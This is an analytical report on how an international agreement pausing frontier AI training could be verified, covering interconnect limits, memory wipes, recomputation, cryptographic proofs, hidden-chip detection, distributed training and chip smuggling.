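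An agreement meant to prevent surges would have to limit how many chips run, or how much power they use, regardless of what they are used for. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, now measures how many agents a system can support per megawatt. Inspectors could use that figure and a power reading to make a rough estimate of the maximum number of agents running. A limit on chips or power would restrict ordinary customers just as much, so it would cost the industry far more than a limit on training alone.

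## Whether permitted data centers can be shown not to be training

Several proposals would let data centers keep serving ordinary customers and forbid only certain training. Because inference and training use the same chips, verifiers of such an agreement have to check how the chips are used as well as where they are.

How much inspectors need to know depends on the rule. To verify a cap on the number of chips, they only have to check what each party owns and look for undeclared clusters. A ban on certain kinds of AI development also requires them to check how the chips are used. Even then, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they don't need to confirm what an operator says about its other work, such as which model answered which customer.

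In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed an early way to check how chips are used. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would take the logs from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the declared training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

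Shavit's scheme depends on tamper-proof software inside the chip. Several newer designs put the monitoring equipment on the cables outside the chip, so that governments could add it to existing data centers and neither side would have to trust a chip the other had made or altered. Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules based on training compute still rely on developers' own reports.

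There are five main methods:

| Method | What a passed check shows | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limits | Groups of chips exchanged too little data for ordinary large-scale training | How much data moved, and when |
| Memory wipes | Almost nothing the machines had stored survived | How much memory the machines have |
| Recording and recomputing | The sampled outputs came from the declared models and inputs | Fingerprints of the traffic and a verdict on each sample |
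| Compartmentalization | The work consisted of small, separate jobs | Limits on the size of each job |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The sampled outputs came from a model fixed in advance | The proof and, usually, the model's basic structure |

### Limiting traffic between racks

An interconnect limit, based on Scher and Thiergart's idea, keeps chips in small pods whose outside connections are too slow for joint training. The operator makes each pod just large enough to run the models it serves and removes the fast connections between pods. A device on each pod's remaining connection caps how much data can pass per second.

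Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes (MB) per second for a rack of 72 chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that each chip handles up to about 10,000 tokens per second when it serves a large model, at about two bytes per token. The rack's text traffic is then

**72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second**

or about a seventh of the cap. An update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is one terabyte. Sending it would take

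**10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds**

or about 28 hours. In ordinary training, the copies might exchange an update every 10 seconds, so the cap would make the same run roughly 10,000 times slower.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype of a network traffic monitor in a project supervised by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100), and installed software that reported the traffic between them every 15 seconds. Training two small language models produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would therefore allow this inference but make training impractically slow. The monitor also flagged a training run that used about a hundredth of the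 usual traffic.

Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the cap, so a working system would need an exception for that. One option is to load models through a server that the inspectors trust, which would first check that each model is approved.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software monitors for interconnect limits with a couple of person-weeks of work, and the monitors reveal little because they report only amounts of data. But the prototype ran small models on four chips, far fewer than a full data center has. It also left out the experiments that take up much of a lab's research compute, which may produce different traffic. Its software ran on the operator's own machines, where a dishonest operator could falsify the readings, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version trivially spoofable. Rival states would need separate, secure hardware on every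 link. The main doubt is that reinforcement learning and low-communication training methods reduce the difference between training and inference traffic.

The size of the pods also determines how small a training run the method can rule out. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s is equivalent to about 170 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes for its limit on unmonitored clusters, one rack could reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks without exchanging data with other racks. Smaller pods would lower that risk but couldn't run the largest models. Interconnect limits alone are therefore better suited to an agreement on models larger than today's best than to one with MIRI's much lower threshold.

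Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* takes that approach. The company, which develops verification technology, would limit each pod's memory as well as its traffic. The company estimates that training a model takes at least six times as much fast memory as running it, so training a model ten times the size of the one a pod serves would take at least 60 times as much memory as the pod needs for serving. A router approved by both sides would also send each customer request to a random pod, which makes it harder for pods to work together.

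This design would restrict developers more than a simple cap would. An AI agent that searches the web or runs code would have to do so from machines outside the pod, and staff could no longer debug or install software freely inside it. As of its design brief, Lucid Computing had not built the system or let anyone try to attack it, but was planning a first version for testing.

### Wiping the machines' memory

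A training run has to store its latest parameters between steps. If inspectors regularly had everything in a pod erased and allowed only approved models back in, parameter changes could not build up over weeks. With the 10 MB cap and a daily wipe, less than 0.9 terabytes could enter a rack between wipes, which isn't enough for one full update to the trillion-parameter model.

The hard part is proving that a machine someone else controls has really been erased. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method that works by leaving no room for anything else:

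1. The inspectors send a short random number, which the machine expands into enough data to fill its memory.
2. They ask for the values stored at random locations.
3. The machine has to answer within a time limit that is too short for recalculating a missing value.

Amodo Design, an engineering firm, assumes a limit of one millisecond. The server processor it tested can do about 41,000 of the necessary calculations in that time, so the firm arranges the data to make recreating any tested value take at least 65,536 calculations. Inspectors learn nothing about what was in the memory before.

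The firm first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and erased an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 MB of working memory. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200s ran the calculations. Scaled up to one tray of a GB200 rack, those measurements imply that a wipe would take about 43 minutes without the disks but could take more than 24 hours with them. The disks add so much time because a drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged only about 160 when the firm filled it completely. Nobody has yet timed a wipe of an actual GB200 rack.

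Some memory also stays unwiped because the operating system and the erasing program need it to run. Amodo Design expects that further work can reduce this to less than one gibibyte, about a thousandth of the size of a trillion-parameter model.

The main drawback of wiping is lost working time. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of a pod's time, which a company could probably tolerate. A 24-hour wipe every week would take up a seventh of it. Amodo Design is therefore looking at writing to several disks at once, erasing only part of a system at a time, and keeping storage outside the trays. Wiping a full data center would be harder because its network switches also have memory, and everything that can exchange data has to be wiped at the same time.

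### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

Traffic caps and memory wipes don't tell inspectors which model the chips ran. For that, they can record what goes in and out of a pod and later repeat some of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a system of this kind for two rival states:

1. A device on each pod's connection copies the traffic and calculates hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the data stays at the site.
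2. The operator keeps the data, or whatever it needs to recreate it, and a record of which job each part belongs to.
3. The inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers at the site.
4. At least three separately built systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation.
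5. If the systems agree, they release a short verdict that both sides can read.

The operator can't change its account of the jobs afterward, because the inspectors already hold the hashes, and it can't predict which jobs they will choose. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar system in which inspectors request thousands of audits a day, chosen based on the operator's records, at random or in any other way they like.

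*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recording device in which each side checks the same hashes on its own processors, so neither has to trust the other's electronics. Glass fiber splitters give each side an identical copy of everything that leaves the device, so the operator can see that it sends out only hashes. Cankaya prefers this design to a chip that both states would trust, because nuclear arms control researchers have worked on trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with very simple devices.

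A matching recomputation proves that a declared job happened as described, but not that the chips did nothing else. To rule out other work, inspectors would need to account for all the traffic and compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. They might also use memory wipes, and they would need guards, cameras and sensors to make sure data leaves only through the monitored cables.

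Ideally, the inspecting government learns only the hashes and the verdicts. But its computers on site would handle model parameters and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from them could matter. These computers might fill as few as three racks, so guarding them very closely is more practical than guarding a whole data center as closely.

Cankaya aims for a cost of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, with installation in weeks or months. These figures are engineering goals, not measurements from a completed installation.

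Recomputation also may not reproduce the original results exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya thinks operators can solve this by recording the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was split across chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Lucid Computing, however, expects that developers will have to redesign some of their models and software before recomputation works reliably.

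Some parts of the system are mature. Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network. But Cankaya's design is still a working draft, and other parts don't exist yet, including a hardwired filter to remove hidden signals from network traffic. Nobody has published a breakdown of all the traffic that enters and leaves an AI data center, so it's uncertain how much data the system would have to record.

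### How small a sample is enough

Repeating all of a data center's work would require a second data center. Random sampling avoids this, because a cheater who runs many false jobs is likely to have at least one of them checked. The chance of finding at least one follows the same formula as repeated attempts at a hard problem, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the fraction of recorded jobs that are false and *n* is the number that inspectors check at random. The table gives this chance for several sample sizes, assuming that each check of a false job exposes it:

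| Jobs checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of the requests were false, inspectors who checked 3,000 of the day's requests, or about one in 5.7 million, would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false request. A fleet ten times as large would need no more checks, because the required sample depends on the share of requests that are false.

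The inspectors' chance of catching a false request also grows over time. If false requests used as much computing as the average request, and 0.1% of requests were false, they would occupy 200 of this fleet's chips. With H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 200 chips would take nearly five months. By then the inspectors would have checked more than 400,000 requests and almost certainly found a false one. Even if only 0.01% of requests were false, the inspectors would have a better than 99.9% chance of finding one within a month.

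A failed check is only useful if the inspectors can tell what caused it, which could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed a number in memory. If honest errors affected one job in 10,000, the inspectors would see a mismatch about every three days. Treating every mismatch as a violation would destroy the agreement, but cheating would go undeterred if the inspectors dismissed them all. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure typical error rates in advance and agree on a series of closer investigations that ends with a finding of either error or intent.

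### Showing that the work consists of small jobs

Even if inspectors recompute a program perfectly, they must still determine whether it counts as training. A human expert could often tell from the code, but the operator may not want to show it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes checking how the work is structured instead.

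A workload is compartmentalized if it divides into separate jobs that each start from a model and code the operator fixed in advance, and that each need little input and little computing. Answering customers' requests is normally compartmentalized. Even a million-token request is only about 2 MB, and the next customer's answer doesn't depend on that request.

Training a frontier model does not fit, because each step needs the result of the step before. For a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, Lucid Computing's estimate of training memory implies that a single step would depend on at least six terabytes of data, about three million times the size of the million-token request. Treating the entire run as one job wouldn't make it fit either, since a run on a trillion tokens processes a million times as many tokens as the request.

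The operator would show, for a random sample of jobs, that it can reproduce the recorded output within agreed limits on data and computing. The inspectors would not have to see the model, the code or the customers' text, and their own computers would not have to handle the operator's secrets. The operator would still have to record its traffic and repeat some jobs, so this should take about as many resources as other recomputation.

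Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass these checks while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to do so. If other researchers confirm this, compartmentalization would solve the hardest part of the problem with much less risk to trade secrets than Cankaya's main design. The claim covers only frontier training, so an agreement that also banned much smaller runs would still need other checks.

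### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The operator would publish a fingerprint of an approved model and record the data center's traffic as before. When the inspectors picked a job, the operator would produce a proof that this model, applied to the recorded input, gave the recorded output. The inspectors could check the proof off site on their own computers, so the data center would not need a shared audit room.

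Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing than the work they verify. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The processing takes roughly 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which the same chip can do in well under a second. This is why many analyses call such proofs impractical for frontier AI.

Cankaya points out that proving only a sample of requests makes the computing load much more manageable. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips about 11,000. If all 11,000 succeeded, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests that day were false. Those 100 chips would be 0.05% of the example fleet of 200,000. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take ten times as many chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. That estimate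 extends a trend measured on much smaller models, so it may not hold.

Two problems remain even if it does. These proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, and nobody has yet shown that a proof can efficiently reproduce the chips' exact rounding. Most of the systems also reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers, although they hide its parameters. Developers might object, since the structure can be a trade secret.

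*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers an alternative that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It relies on the observation that two models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal calculations. The method covers only inference with a finished model, but Peigné and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could cover frontier training, which would let developers prove facts about a permitted run without revealing their methods.

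### Switching chips off until the checks are ready

Until these methods work, governments that want strong assurance can have the unverified chips switched off, as MIRI's treaty text would require. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing. OpenAI's data centers imply a power draw of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so even 1,000 running chips in a hall of 100,000 would draw 1.1 megawatts. A trusted meter on the hall's power supply should detect that immediately, and it would not reveal anything about models or customers to inspectors.

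The fallback gets more expensive the longer it lasts, because companies and their customers lose the use of the chips. A government could shorten it by installing the simplest checks first and restoring power hall by hall. Lucid Computing presents traffic limits as a first phase, followed by recording and recomputation. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would probably be enough for interconnect limits, though they see many drawbacks.

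Even the first phase would be a large job. If the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were all in pods the size of a GB200 rack, there would be about 118,000 pods. To equip them all within a year, crews would have to finish more than 320 a day, and they would need a stock of devices that both sides had already examined.

Being ready would also require tests on complete racks with the models and software that companies use, followed by determined attacks from people paid to defeat the checks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a review by Amodo Design that rates such adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid plans an 18-month program in which one team builds a system and another tries to break it. The program's targets include detecting moved chips and traffic above an approved level.

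Traffic limits could plausibly be ready well before the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for a full verification system, because they use ordinary network equipment and don't require access to anyone's data. Recomputation will probably take longer, since both sides would have to agree on the audit computers as well as the recording devices. Research clusters might stay off the longest, because their experiments include permitted training, which traffic limits would block, and nobody has tested how well the checks handle mixed work. Much of the safety research that a pause is meant to allow would then have to wait too, unless an agreement made separate arrangements for it.

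## Whether hidden or scattered chips could add up to a large program

Traffic caps, memory wipes and recomputation work only on chips that inspectors can reach. A state could break an agreement by training on chips it had never reported. It might put them in one secret data center or split them among many small sites. It might also try linking ordinary phones and computers instead of using AI chips.

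| Case | What it would take | What would probably reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One secret data center | Tens of thousands of undeclared chips, a concealed building and steady power | Gaps in sales records, construction work, cooling equipment, staff |
| Many small sites | At least as many chips, and training methods that tolerate slow connections | Gaps in sales records, the number of people involved, an inspection of any one site |
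| Consumer devices | A noticeable fraction of the world's phones and computers | The size of the effort |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody monitors. They sort the measures in eight published proposals by task and ask which would stop working as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, although the proposals concentrate on chips already monitored.

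### How much a small missing share could do

At 35% of its peak 16-bit speed, one H100 running for a year does

**990 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP**

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If an agreement had begun then and 0.1% of them had stayed undeclared, those 20,000 chips could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a little under half of what it took to train Grok 4, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list. If 1.5% had stayed undeclared, the 300,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than six times the compute used to train Grok 4. At least one proposal would accept a share close to 1.5%. Plan A would track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary.

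A secret program would also need compute for experiments. If only 9.6% of its compute went into the final training run, the share that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the smaller fleet could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, roughly what was used to train GPT-4. The larger fleet could train one with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A program that started from a stolen model or copied published methods could skip many of the experiments and use more of its compute for the final run.

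Declared chips could do far more than hidden ones. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to do a year's work by the 300,000 hidden chips in about nine weeks. A hidden program is therefore unlikely to win a race in which declared chips are unrestricted. It becomes dangerous when an agreement limits the use of declared chips and the cheater can run the program undetected for a year or more.

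The same percentage also means more as the stock grows:

| Undeclared share | Stock of 20 million (end of 2025) | Stock of 50 million (about the end of 2026) | Stock of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 chips, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year | 50,000 chips, 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 chips, 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.5% | 300,000 chips, 3 × 10²⁷ | 750,000 chips, 8 × 10²⁷ | 3 million chips, 3 × 10²⁸ |

By the end of 2026, then, a 0.1% gap would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training within a year. The hidden fleet grows like this only if some new chips keep going untracked. If an agreement tracked every chip made after it began, a hidden fleet of 20,000 chips would not grow, and its share would fall to 0.04% once the total stock reached 50 million. This is a reason to start tracking early, even before there is agreement on a limit. The hidden chips would still pose a risk, because if algorithms became three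 times as efficient each year, the same 20,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken 180,000 at the start.

### Looking for a secret data center

Public information already identifies the owners of most of the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Another 1.1 million are in its figures for China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

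A million chips is about 5% of the total, more than three times the 1.5% in the example. That is the most someone could be hiding, and the real number is probably far lower, since a small company's unannounced purchase isn't part of a secret program. Governments could also demand the sales records that Epoch AI has to infer. But an inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, and it looked only for the largest sites.

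Cooling equipment is the main feature that identifies data centers in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and gives off all of it as heat. Removing that heat usually requires a large array of cooling towers or chillers beside a fairly small building, which few ordinary buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classifies buildings found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small and nobody was trying to hide the buildings, so 10,000 H100-equivalents is only a rough threshold for detection, and intelligence agencies may do better.

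Electricity records can narrow the search for hidden chips but are rarely conclusive. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and its records might not show a site that has its own generators. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to a site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

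By these estimates, a single site with 20,000 H100-equivalents should be visible if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Running at 35% of peak performance, 100,000 H100s could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, or about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. The larger fleet in the example, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, would be much harder to hide in one place because it would need about 330 megawatts at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power.

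*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state trying to hide chips could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the construction than the finished site, although maintenance could still reveal it. Chips hidden underground would be much easier to maintain. The paper finds that no single detection method rules out the underwater option, but several together make it much harder.

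### Why MIRI would follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret data centers. One of their three reasons is that even a small data center can be worrying. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could combine 20 such sites for one training run. Even if the run cost 30% more than at a single site, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

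Their next reason is that a search for data centers would mostly find ones that aren't used for AI. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to other work. Some data centers also run classified government networks that no state would willingly open to inspectors. Their last reason is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories making the relevant chips. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for new data centers, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable against a hostile state.

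Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by a different route. A satellite has more trouble with a small site than with a large one, but a chip's serial number is just as easy to record wherever the chip ends up. In the system they describe, inspectors would:

- record every AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation
- refuse transfers to anyone outside the system by default
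- halt production at any factory they could not track

Bottlenecks in the supply chain make it harder to produce advanced AI chips in secret. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC dominates the packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and that the system would be good enough to control new chips.

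This analysis assumes that someone trustworthy keeps the records. It doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China also makes its own AI chips, and a government that wanted a hidden reserve could have a domestic factory underreport production. Foreign inspectors would therefore need access to the factory as well as its records.

Tracking also has to continue after the sale. The low-tech method is to visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay. A newer method checks roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may just be busy. The check depends on a secret key inside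 the chip, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem.

None of this finds chips that disappeared before tracking began. For those, an agreement would depend on each party's initial declaration, old sales records and people who know where the chips went.

### People who know about the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence that a state is complying:

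| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but need much more research | Untrusted suppliers and insecure older chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Not yet proven against a hostile state | May need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors that measure power use and other signs of activity | Not yet proven against a hostile state | Probably need a separate trusted cluster to analyze the data |
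| Whistleblower programs | Ready with little preparation | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Ready with little preparation | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other treaties | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people are therefore the ones available now. The paper expects that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and it treats satellite images and public information as supplements because they are less robust. The layers that rely on people are also useful for finding hidden sites, because an engineer who once worked in both a declared data center and a hidden one can describe both, while a power meter in the declared one can't detect the other.

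The chance that a whistleblower exposes a program depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each of 500 people independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, exposure is 99% likely. The likelihood falls to 39% if there are only 50 people, or if there are 500 but each has a 0.1% chance. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and tell most of them little, so the lower likelihood may be more realistic for a state than for a company.

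A large program also has trouble keeping its staff small, because people have to repair failed hardware and obtain spare parts. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues report, a hidden fleet of 20,000 chips would have about ten hardware failures a day, and one of 300,000 would have more than 140.

### Many small sites

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives two conditions for a limit on training to work. Training dangerous models must require large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and models small enough to escape the limit must be safe. Distributed training, in which distant sites train one model together, threatens the first condition.

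Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their results. The sites exchange far less data than in ordinary training, so a normal internet connection may be enough. But these methods waste computation, because the copies diverge between exchanges and the sites compress what they send. A small site also has too little memory for a large model, so the developer may have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

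Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how much is lost. The paper, also from MIRI, models a developer who keeps every site below MIRI's proposed reporting threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and finishes within two years. Its measure of useful compute is

**total operations × *η* × *χ***

where *η* is the efficiency of training across separate sites, and *χ* is a further penalty for a model whose size doesn't suit the amount of training. For a run equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's proposed ban, the two factors leave about 78% of the operations useful. At 10²⁶ FLOP they leave about 8%.

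Rahman estimates that the hardware for a scattered run would cost about $1.6 million at 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion at 10²⁶. Because of the penalty for the model's size, the 10²⁶ run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a normal data center. Scattering is therefore a cheap way to get around a low limit, but reaching the frontier that way would be very expensive. The penalty is much smaller if the sites can be larger, so the reporting threshold matters a great deal.

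These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from small experiments to much larger runs, so they could be much too high or much too low. Rahman usually assumes that performance gets worse beyond the tested scale. But a decentralized training run for a model called Covenant-72B later compressed its data about nine times as much as the simulator had assumed, with almost no loss of quality.

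The largest successful training run on scattered chips has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Measured against Grok 4, that is around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of MIRI's limit. The run also used dedicated AI chips, though in different places.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its reporting threshold, which had counted only computing speed. The limit is 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force it to use five times as many sites.

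MIRI thinks such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. It would need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, and a single report or surprise inspection could expose the network. This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run but much less so near 10²⁴ FLOP, where Rahman's figures imply that a handful of sites and a small, trusted staff would be enough. The very low limit that MIRI favors for safety is therefore also the easiest to evade by scattering chips. The best protection against this is to have accounted for the chips beforehand.

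If scattered training keeps improving, *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the reporting threshold further, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or having intelligence agencies do the searching. A lower threshold would mean more sites to inspect and more intrusion, and a competent state might disguise its traffic. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that nobody could control it without controlling all distributed computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest skeptical position and accepts that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. That seems possible for models as capable as today's, since algorithms are improving too. For now, scattered training still loses efficiency at large scale, which counts against Mueller's view.

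### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Consumer devices far outnumber AI chips, but they are slow, have little memory and connect through ordinary networks. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The article says the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not secretly. Gaming cards are a closer substitute for AI chips, and cryptocurrency miners have pooled them before. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a large pool assembled for AI.

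The estimate is for a 2026 frontier model. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, matching that model would take only about 2–3% of the devices. Growth in the number and speed of consumer devices would reduce the share further. Under Plan A, governments would act if consumer computing power were on course to reach about twice its current level, which at present rates would happen in the mid-2030s. They could then limit production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

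Some critics of Plan A say that tracking chips would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the tracking would resemble the regulation of addictive medicines, where factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections while most people are unaffected. This comparison is fair as long as the rules cover chips that cost up to $40,000 each and sit in data centers, but it would fail if inspectors had to monitor gaming computers in people's homes.

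### What smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best AI chips out of China. This effort is the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and the results are discouraging. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips amount to more than 2% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates more than 3%. Both estimates exceed the 1.5% in the example.

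Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered insignificant, a drop in the ocean compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's statement covers only the known cases, whereas the researchers are estimating the total, and neither of their figures is a direct count. By ChinaTalk's numbers, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the AI compute inside China.

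In March 2026 a US grand jury indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, over alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.

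Hiding chips from treaty inspectors is a somewhat different problem from smuggling them. The exporter had no right to inspect Chinese data centers, and the Chinese government had no duty to report what was in them. An agreement would create both that right and that duty. On the other hand, most smugglers are private traders seeking profit, while a state hiding chips for a breakout could use its own customs service and intelligence agencies.

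The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on where exported chips go. The original text, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification within 180 days. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision, made the timed-reply check one of several options, along with periodic audits and certifications by American companies that control the chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement.

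Industry and the bill's sponsors disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. An Nvidia tool announced in December 2025 can already show customers which country their chips are in. The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office, CBO (2026), expects the bill to require ten more full-time employees, at $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

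Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move the chips back for the visit. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but nuclear inspectors found the same problem with scheduled visits, and a regulator could fix it without a new law.

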